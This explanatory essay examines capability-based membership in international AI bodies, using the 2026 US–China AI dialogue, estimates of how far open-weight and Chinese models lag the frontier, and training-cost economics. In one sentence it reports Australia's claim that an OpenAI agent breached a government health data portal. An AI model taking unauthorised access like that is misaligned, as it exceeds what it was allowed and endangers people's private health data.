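# Membership by AI capability: what happens to the list when capability spreads

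## What does it mean to admit members by AI capability?

Governments have founded or proposed many international bodies to deal with artificial intelligence (AI), and each needs a rule about who may join. Some admit every state, while others admit states that share certain values, usually human rights and democracy. A rarer rule, capability-based membership, gives seats or votes to those who can build or control the most capable AI systems. A state or company that meets such a rule is a capability holder. Companies have a claim to membership because they train most of the leading models.

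Membership rules can depend on facts that change at very different rates. Statehood hardly ever changes. A government's commitment to democracy can weaken, though usually over years, and the other members can argue about whether it has. The ability to build a leading AI system depends on chips, money, skilled people and methods that others may copy, so a membership list that is accurate when written may soon be wrong.

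### How existing bodies admit members

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classified fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments by their requirements for entry. The paper aims to show where WAICO fits among them. WAICO is a body that China proposed in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai and membership open to any sovereign state.

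| Entry code | Bodies and instruments |
|---|---|
| Open to every state (4) | WAICO (proposed); China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023; UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics; UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel |
| Shared values (4) | Global Partnership on AI; G7 Hiroshima Process; Council of Europe AI Convention; International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| Regional (3) | African Union strategy; ASEAN guide; EU AI Act |
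| "Club" (3) | BRICS statement; Bletchley summit; Seoul summit |
| Capability (1) | OECD AI Principles |

The only entry under capability, the OECD AI Principles, is doubtful. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich market economies, and the paper gives no separate reason for coding its principles this way. Elsewhere, the paper groups them with the Council of Europe convention and the G7 code as instruments that tie AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which would fit the values gate better. The label "club" is also puzzling, because it is not among the four possible gates listed in the method section. At a summit such as Bletchley, which the British government hosted in 2023, the host chose the guests, and the strength of a state's AI industry may well have counted in the choice without anyone writing it down as a test.

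Guey and colleagues acknowledge that all of this coding is their own judgement and that other readers might score individual cases differently. They have not yet run the usual check, in which several people code the same documents independently and compare results. They also chose the fifteen bodies for prominence, while another inventory counts more than a hundred. The table therefore does not show what share of AI bodies uses each gate. It does suggest that, among prominent bodies, a pure capability test is very rare and possibly absent.

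The paper's account of what each membership rule gains and gives up is more useful than the count. A body of like-minded states accepts fewer members in exchange for cohesion, while a body open to all accepts thin common commitments in exchange for breadth. Their agendas differ accordingly. In the paper's coding, bodies that screen by values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to all give more room to sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues do not apply this reasoning to capability, but it extends easily. Admitting members by capability gives up both shared values and breadth to include the few governments whose developers make the most powerful systems.

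### The US–China dialogue

The clearest current case is the regular dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. They are its only members, and it has no charter and, as far as its reported terms go, no written entry test. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for the technology. China's state news agency, Xinhua, kept to the ordinary term in *Urgent* (2026), but its account matches the American one in substance. In both, the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, open a communication channel for AI incidents, and hold another round in November.

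The forum grew out of trade talks, which complicates its use as an example. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) relays a statement by China's Commerce Ministry that the first session was part of the existing trade consultations. The two trade leads, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, ran that session in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. So the forum may have these two members because of a tariff dispute. Capability still better explains why they discuss AI there. The United States negotiates trade with many governments, but it agreed on an alert channel for AI with China. The two countries are in different regions and have different political systems, but both are at the top of the field. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by VOA, holds that the United States is ahead but that China is close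 enough to believe it can catch up.

The channel's scope is narrow, and neither government has explained publicly what kind of incident would justify using it. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent (a system that carries out tasks online by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that injure people or do heavy economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. The experts VOA consulted did not expect talks on comprehensive governance.

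In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that American laboratories must keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement deserves some caution because no written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. NDTV's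 *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI in general terms, and the US government had not published its own account at that point.

Shenzhen was a leaders' meeting, separate from the round of the dialogue promised for November. The two governments had confirmed that round for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an undated report that refers to Bessent's remarks of the 10th. On 24 November, Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

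### The case for such membership, and the objection of the excluded

One argument for admitting members by capability is that a limit on dangerous systems has little effect unless the governments with authority over the developers accept it. Even incident alerts depend on those governments. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other. Each can impose such a duty on a leading developer at home, while most governments have no such developer. The other argument is that agreement is easier among fewer members. Two parties have one relationship to settle, while the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, and every added member brings interests to satisfy and secrets to protect. The US-China dialogue gives this second argument only moderate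 support. The two leaders agreed on a channel at a single summit, but two months later the word "incident" still had no public definition, and Chan, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A small membership also does not help much when one member objects to the enterprise, and Trump told the other leaders at Shenzhen that his country opposes any form of "globalist regulation".

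States without a seat reply that they bear the consequences. Australia has said that an agent of the American company OpenAI breached a government health data portal, which is close to Triolo's example of an incident, yet the new channel runs only between Washington and Beijing. The argument from control explains why the builders must be included, but only the claim about small numbers gives a reason to exclude anyone else. Xi warned in July that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) recounts. A Chinese commentary on the November agenda, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, likewise calls for more countries to be heard. These appeals would be more persuasive if China did not hold one of the two seats. Still, the excluded states have other places to go. Guey and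 colleagues present WAICO as an attractive alternative for states that have felt like guests in the existing system. They find that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in their sample makes the global gap in AI capacity its central business, whereas six of the other seven do. If a small body drives outsiders into a rival one, that is a drawback to weigh against its quick agreement.

### Weights, training compute and the frontier

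Knowing how AI models are built and shared helps in judging who "has" an AI capability. A modern AI model is a very large calculation that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of data and gradually adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The trained weights are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training, and can usually modify it too. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

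Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Lawmakers setting a legal threshold tend to pick a round power of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take a little over three hundred years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips at full speed would take less than twelve days. Computing on that scale is expensive and hard to hide, which makes compute attractive as a test. But compute measures what went into a model, and a better training method can get the same performance from fewer operations.

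The frontier is the level of the most capable AI systems at a given date. As it advances, a developer can cross a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP and still be far behind the leaders, and a system that was once at the frontier may be ordinary a few years later.

### Two separate threats to the list

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others. Before it begins, it is easy to say who holds the capability, because one developer in one country trains the system, stores the weights and runs the model, all under one government's authority. The capability spreads when training gets cheaper and a second developer builds something as good, when the first developer publishes its weights, or when a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the stronger one, a technique called distillation. Suppose a company in one country trains a model and releases it openly, and a ministry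 in a second country modifies it and runs it on rented computers in a third. None of the three controls the other copies. Limiting membership to builders would leave out some of those who could do harm with the model, but admitting everyone with a copy would let in almost anybody and lose the advantage of small numbers.

Entrenchment occurs when nobody reapplies the membership test, even if the test is clear. Early members keep their seats or powers after the facts that justified them have changed, so a member that has fallen far behind can still vote. Sitting members also keep out newcomers that have caught up, because admitting them would mean sharing influence, and many rules let them refuse.

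A membership rule can suffer from diffusion or entrenchment without the other. Suppose a body tests every candidate each January and seats whoever passes. No member stays on after failing the test, but if copies of the leading models circulate freely, the test may not produce a list that anyone can defend. Now suppose only two states can build leading systems, everyone agrees which two, and a third state then displaces one of them. The capability has not spread, since there are still two holders, but a body with permanent seats has the wrong members. The remedies also differ. Regular re-testing doesn't clarify a test whose terms are ambiguous, and a sharper definition of "holding" doesn't remove a member that can veto its own removal. Diffusion can make entrenchment worse, though, because each new holder outside a fixed list makes the list less accurate.

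The US–China dialogue faces the second danger far more than the first. It names its two members, so its membership stays clear however far capability spreads. But its reported terms contain no procedure for admitting a third government. A state that caught up with the leaders would get a seat only if both current members offered one. Draft treaties that give these two governments a standing council would write the same problem into law.

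## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

The faster followers catch up, the sooner a list of capability holders goes out of date. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, the time between a leading developer reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Estimates from 2026 mostly fall between two and eight months. Different evaluators' estimates for a single model can vary that widely, so the range does not come only from differences between strong and weak followers.

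### How to compute a lag

The calculation needs a benchmark, which is a standard test that many models have taken, or an index that combines several benchmarks. Take the follower's score on the day its model came out. Then search the leaders' past results for the first model that scored at least as high, and subtract that model's release date from the follower's. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as a formula:

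gap = D − T

D is the date the follower's model came out. T is the date when a proprietary model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached the same score or a higher one.

Raschka (2026) applied this method to open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026. He used scores from the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the tests behind the firm's Intelligence Index change from version to version. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and its weights became public on 4 November. The first proprietary model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, on 1 September. Kimi's lag at release was therefore 64 days.

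By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and Kimi was still the best open-weight model. A lag recomputed daily grows by one day each day until a better follower appears, and then it drops, whereas the lag at release stays fixed. Any figure quoted for Kimi therefore needs to specify which lag it measures.

The release date is also open to argument. Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Counting from the earlier date gives a lag of 52 days. The November date is the right one for measuring when outsiders could run the model. Even the October date is too late for measuring when Moonshot became able to build it, since the company must have finished training the model before unveiling it.

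Other well-known open-weight models were between two and six months behind on the same index when they were released. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

All of these figures are for levels that followers have already reached. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with a score of 368. No open-weight model had matched it, and nobody can yet know how long that will take.

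### What other evaluators found

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they identified the best open-weight model then available on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They then looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

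That result depends heavily on the word "significantly". Index scores carry a margin of error, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, which is generous to the follower. When they required its central score to be strictly higher, which is closer to Raschka's method, the average rose to six months. The choice matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April. It scored 151.6, with a margin from 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5, with a margin from 151 to 161. Kimi's central score is lower, but the margins overlap so much that the two models could easily be level.

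*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers only skill in cyberattacks. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, each aimed at a specific skill such as finding a flaw in software. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these as the best American models from four months earlier. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. The range that AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September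 2025.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model in the study, fits that range less well. On the short tasks, AISI judged it comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) used the same results to place it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was more than eight months older. On the cyber range, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyberattacks even when new. DeepSeek was therefore at least seven months behind the leaders on that test. AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

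AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. To combine such different tests, it adapted a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

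pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the record of which tasks each model had solved. It gave the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

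Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-data company, measured the gap in scores, which doesn't show how far behind the followers are in time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports the firm's finding that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by 3 per cent in October, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. The October figure comes from a single leaderboard, LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

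### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in time

A small gap in scores can go with a long lag, so a model that is 3 per cent behind is not necessarily almost level. In Raschka's figures for 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 14 points ahead of Ergo, a distance the leaders had taken 84 days to cover. Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of Kimi, more than twice as far, but Kimi's lag was only 93 days because the leaders had moved faster in the autumn than in the summer.

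The gap in scores and the lag can even move in opposite directions. If the leaders make no progress for a year while a follower climbs to just below their score, the gap in scores almost disappears, but the lag passes twelve months. If a leader releases a far better model, the gap in scores jumps, but the release adds nothing to the follower's lag, because it doesn't change the date when somebody first reached the follower's score. Kimi would therefore still have been 93 days behind however well Fable 5.2 had done.

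Points on one index also don't translate into points on another. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leader by 31 points on the Progress Index but by only 11 or 12 on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A lag in days at least uses the same unit on every index. Bloomberg's figure is good evidence that Chinese developers gained ground on LiveBench during 2026, but comparing it with the lags requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

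### Why the lags themselves differ

Part of the disagreement is about which skills to test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, found that the model's overall capability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The same evaluator, using the same method, therefore put the model about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for open-weight models on a much narrower skill, working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. No single figure is the true lag, and a body that mainly worries about cyberattacks would have reason to prefer the cyber figure, even if the follower is further behind elsewhere.

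The larger disputes concern tests that developers can see in advance. A company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, or let them get into the training data, and the score rises more than the ability does. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models two months older. CAISI, which included tests that are not public, found a gap of eight months. It also committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not drop tests that favored DeepSeek.

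DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to Opus 4.6 at 91 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96. It was much further behind on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. There it scored 44 per cent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would mean a lag of two months at most, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

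Tuning to public tests probably does not explain all of this. CAISI's set of hacking challenges is public, and DeepSeek V4 Pro still scored only 32 per cent on it, against 71 for GPT-5.5. PortBench and the hacking challenges both require the model to work through many steps, using tools and correcting its mistakes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found a similar split. The lag was four months on the Intelligence Index, but up to eight on tests by the research organisation METR, which measure how long a task a model can finish unaided. AISI suggested that followers may optimise harder for mainstream benchmarks, or that open models may have more trouble with long tasks. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Either way, a lag measured on short public tests probably understates how far behind the follower is.

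A badly run test has the opposite effect, because it can understate what a model can do. Getting a model to perform at its best, which evaluators call elicitation, takes effort, and evaluators often know less about a new follower than about the American models they test all the time. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Evaluators sometimes also have too little data. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than for other models.

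The choice of version also affects the leaders' scores. CAISI ran several American models with some of their safeguards switched off so that they would not refuse dangerous tasks. That is the right choice for learning what their developers can do, but it may produce a longer lag than testing the versions on public sale would.

Finally, all these estimates are based on models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI makes a similar point about leaders that hold back their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons. If Anthropic had a model at Kimi's level two months before it released Fable 5.1, Kimi's real lag behind Anthropic was about four months rather than two. Followers also finish models before they release them, as Moonshot did, so some of the error cancels out. But a leader whose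 model has dangerous cyber capabilities has more reason to delay than a follower trying to win customers. The published lags are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how far behind the followers are.

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

These estimates measure two different gaps. Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones, wherever they come from. CAISI's eight-month estimate and Bloomberg's 3 per cent figure compare China with the United States. The two gaps are easy to confuse because most of the strongest Chinese models tested by outside evaluators have open weights, so the same few models appear in both comparisons.

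Open-weight models and Chinese models are still not the same group. Amazon's Ergo is open and American. Alibaba, a Chinese company, offers its Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service, according to Epoch AI's data. On Raschka's index, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, but the United States leads overall because it also has Fable 5.2. If Moonshot kept its next model private, open-weight models would fall further behind, but China's position would not change.

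The relevant comparison depends on who is seeking a seat. A state's claim should rest on the best model that any developer under its authority can build, whether or not the weights are public. The lag of open-weight models measures how soon people who had no part in building a capability can run it on their own machines. AISI cares about that lag because it is the time network defenders have to prepare. For a membership body, it is an early sign that a short list of builders no longer covers everyone who has the capability.

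### Is the lag getting shorter?

Open-weight models seem to be catching up with closed models on cyber skills. AISI's estimate of the lag, based on its own testing both times, fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months within about a year. But AISI warns that the newer estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

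It is unclear whether the lag in general ability is growing or shrinking. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months, so its later figure of four months is a slight increase. But a one-month change is small, since the same estimate shifts by two months depending on whether catching up is defined loosely or strictly. AISI's trends report found that the lag shrank for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that the trend afterwards depended on the test. Raschka's flagship models show no steady trend either. It is safer to plan for a lag of several months that goes up and down than for one that is about to vanish.

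### What the spread means for a seat

A body could admit any developer within six months of the leader. Later drafts might well include a seemingly precise rule like this. The table applies it to two Chinese developers, using the models they released in April and June 2026.

| Model | Who measured, and on what | Lag at release | Within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | about 2 months | Yes |
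| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | about 8 months | No |
| GLM-5.2 | yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall capability | about 6 months | Too close to call |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber range | almost 7 months | No |

Whether the two companies qualify would depend on who did the measuring. Z.ai is a borderline case. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so a literal reading would reject Z.ai for being five days late. CAISI says only that the two models are similar, and no test can measure similarity to within five days.

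States would face the same problem. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was the most capable Chinese model the agency had evaluated. A six-month rule based on CAISI's figure would have excluded China in May 2026, four months before the United States agreed to a two-member dialogue with it. Under DeepSeek's own figures, China would have qualified easily. Both sources have a stake in the answer, since one is an agency of a rival government and the other is the model's developer. CAISI's figure is better evidence because of its private tests and its advance commitment, but an excluded government would hardly accept it from an agency of a sitting member.

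Even if everyone agreed on the test, they would still have to decide when to apply it. Ergo was 175 days behind at release, so Amazon would have qualified on 1 December. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score on 9 June, so a body that recomputed the lag every day would have dropped Amazon after 9 December, unless the company had a better model. A longer limit, say a year, would settle all of these cases, but the same argument would then arise about developers who are about a year behind.

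## Why can followers catch up while leaders stay ahead?

Since 2023 the lag has gone up and down, but followers have neither overtaken the leaders nor dropped far behind. Falling training costs can explain both facts, because they let a small developer build what only a large one could afford a year or two earlier and let the large one build something better with the same money.

### The access effect and the performance effect

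Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. Money buys computing, and computing produces performance:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the performance of the finished model. The function f_h depends on hardware prices, and f_a depends on the quality of the training methods, which the paper calls algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years. Better methods halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on that kind of task cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

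Cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. Pilz and colleagues took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which developed them for training data instead of compute. There, a better method works like extra data, so it always has both effects. A developer with a million examples gets results that used to need more than a million, and can also match its own old results with fewer.

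As training gets cheaper, capabilities spread, but the biggest spenders keep their lead. Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual use the same methods and keep their budgets constant. The large company is the first to build a model that can, for example, find serious software flaws. The medium-sized company gets there later, and the individual later still. By then the large company has a much better model, because its budget also buys more training than before.

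### How long catching up takes

Let the leader spend an amount I on its best model today, and let the follower be able to spend I/R. If the cost of reaching any given level falls by a factor of g each year, the leader's present level will cost I/gᵗ after t years. The follower can afford it once gᵗ = R, which gives

t = ln R / ln g

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, R is 10. If costs fall sixfold a year, the follower needs ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years, to match the leader's current capability. If they fall threefold a year it needs 2.1 years, and if sixtyfold, 0.6 years. By then the leader's unchanged budget buys ten times as much, so the follower is still behind by the same factor. The table gives the lag in months for three sizes of budget gap.

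| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Leader spends 3 times as much | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| 6-fold | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| 16-fold | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 60-fold | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the budget gap, so it grows much more slowly than the gap itself. At g = 6, a follower with a thirtieth of the leader's budget has a tenth as much money as a follower with a third of it, but waits only about three times as long.

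### How fast training gets cheaper

Estimates of g vary enormously. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The number k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The range for this factor is 1 to 50, mainly because k differs so much between generations. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of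 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of 9.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI, measured catching up more directly. For each of a series of scores on the Intelligence Index, the researcher identified models that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median fall of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold, using weights based on the researcher's own judgement. The researcher also judged that the fall over the following year would be about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

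Some of MIRI's lines rest on very few models, and the full *Catch-Up* post lists yearly rates from about 2 to about 30,000, depending on the score. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors, argued in the comments that such scattered results show the method is unreliable. He also noted that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that many newer models "reason" at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use. But he agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year was too low for catching up. For the level of one DeepSeek model, he forecast a fall of about thirteenfold in a year.

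Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and suggests that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. These figures all refer to compute, and the cost in money falls somewhat faster because chips also improve. If methods improve sixfold a year and hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, the combined gain is about 8.5-fold a year, which cuts the wait for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget from 15 months to 13.

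### Why the measured lags are shorter

Most of the lags measured in 2026 were between two and eight months, well short of 13. At g = 6, a four-month lag would mean the leader spent only 1.8 times as much as the follower, and an eight-month lag would mean 3.3 times as much. Either the followers spend much more than a tenth of the leaders' budgets, or catching up is cheaper than an estimate based on the leading models implies, and there is reason to believe both.

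The formula holds the follower's budget constant, but real budgets grow. If the follower triples its spending each year while costs fall sixfold, the combined factor is 18, and the wait drops from 15 months to less than 10. A follower also knows the result is possible, and often roughly how the leader got there, so it can skip experiments that the leader paid for. It may train on the stronger model's answers, which saves more compute. Tuning to public tests makes some lags look shorter than they are.

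MIRI's higher rate, 60-fold a year, seems to fit the evidence best, since it would let a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget catch up in about seven months. This is only weak confirmation, because MIRI's trend lines include followers' models and use a benchmark index that some of the lag estimates also use. Any copying or tuning that shortens the lags also raises MIRI's rate, so the two figures would tend to agree even if methods had improved slowly.

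### Ceilings, secret methods and market power

Followers can close the gap completely when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that, extra spending gave the leaders almost no improvement. The performance effect fades near a ceiling, but the access effect does not, so followers eventually reach the ceiling too. A practical ceiling can come earlier than a technical one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases, where a better model adds little. Benchmarks also have a ceiling, at 100 per cent, where followers will match the leaders' scores even if the leaders are still improving at everything the benchmark doesn't measure.

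Unequal access to methods helps the leaders. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A follower without the newest methods has to rediscover them or hire somebody who knows them, and until then its costs fall more slowly than the leader's. Leaders may also find the important methods first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

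Some methods also cut compute by a larger factor in larger training runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, switching to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about 6-fold in small runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, a big spender gains more than a small one from a discovery they both use. But the largest runs in that study were about 10 million times smaller than a 10^25 FLOP run, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

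Leaders can also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. A company with the best model can build it into products people already use and spend the early profits on the next model. Tucker and colleagues add that a firm with many customers earns more from the same improvement than a firm with few. Such a company might still dominate the market after rivals had matched its models, and a membership test based on capability would miss that power.

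The budget gap can also change. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023. If a leader doubles its budget every year while the follower's stays the same, the lag at g = 6 grows by 4.6 months each year. The measured lags have not grown this way, so the followers must also have raised their spending or found cheaper methods than the leaders used.

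### DeepSeek's record

DeepSeek has published enough about its models to test some of this. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from December 2024, put the training cost at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, reportedly cost $100 million, which implies that training costs fell about fivefold a year. Since V3 was also the better model, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen faster than that.

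However, the two amounts cover different things. DeepSeek counted only the official training of V3 and said it had left out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. An estimate based on hourly rent also leaves out researchers' salaries. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1, a reasoning model built on V3, covers even less because it excludes the cost of V3 itself. These figures help estimate what one more training run would cost a team that already knows how to do it, but a government hoping to build such a team from nothing would pay far more.

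V4-Pro, released in April 2026, gives a cleaner comparison because it can be made in operations instead of dollars. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives

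6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out the later stages of training and all the experiments. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP three years earlier. DeepSeek used roughly that much compute or less to produce a model that CAISI placed close to GPT-5. This closely fits the performance effect, although training a model partly on the outputs of stronger ones would produce the same pattern.
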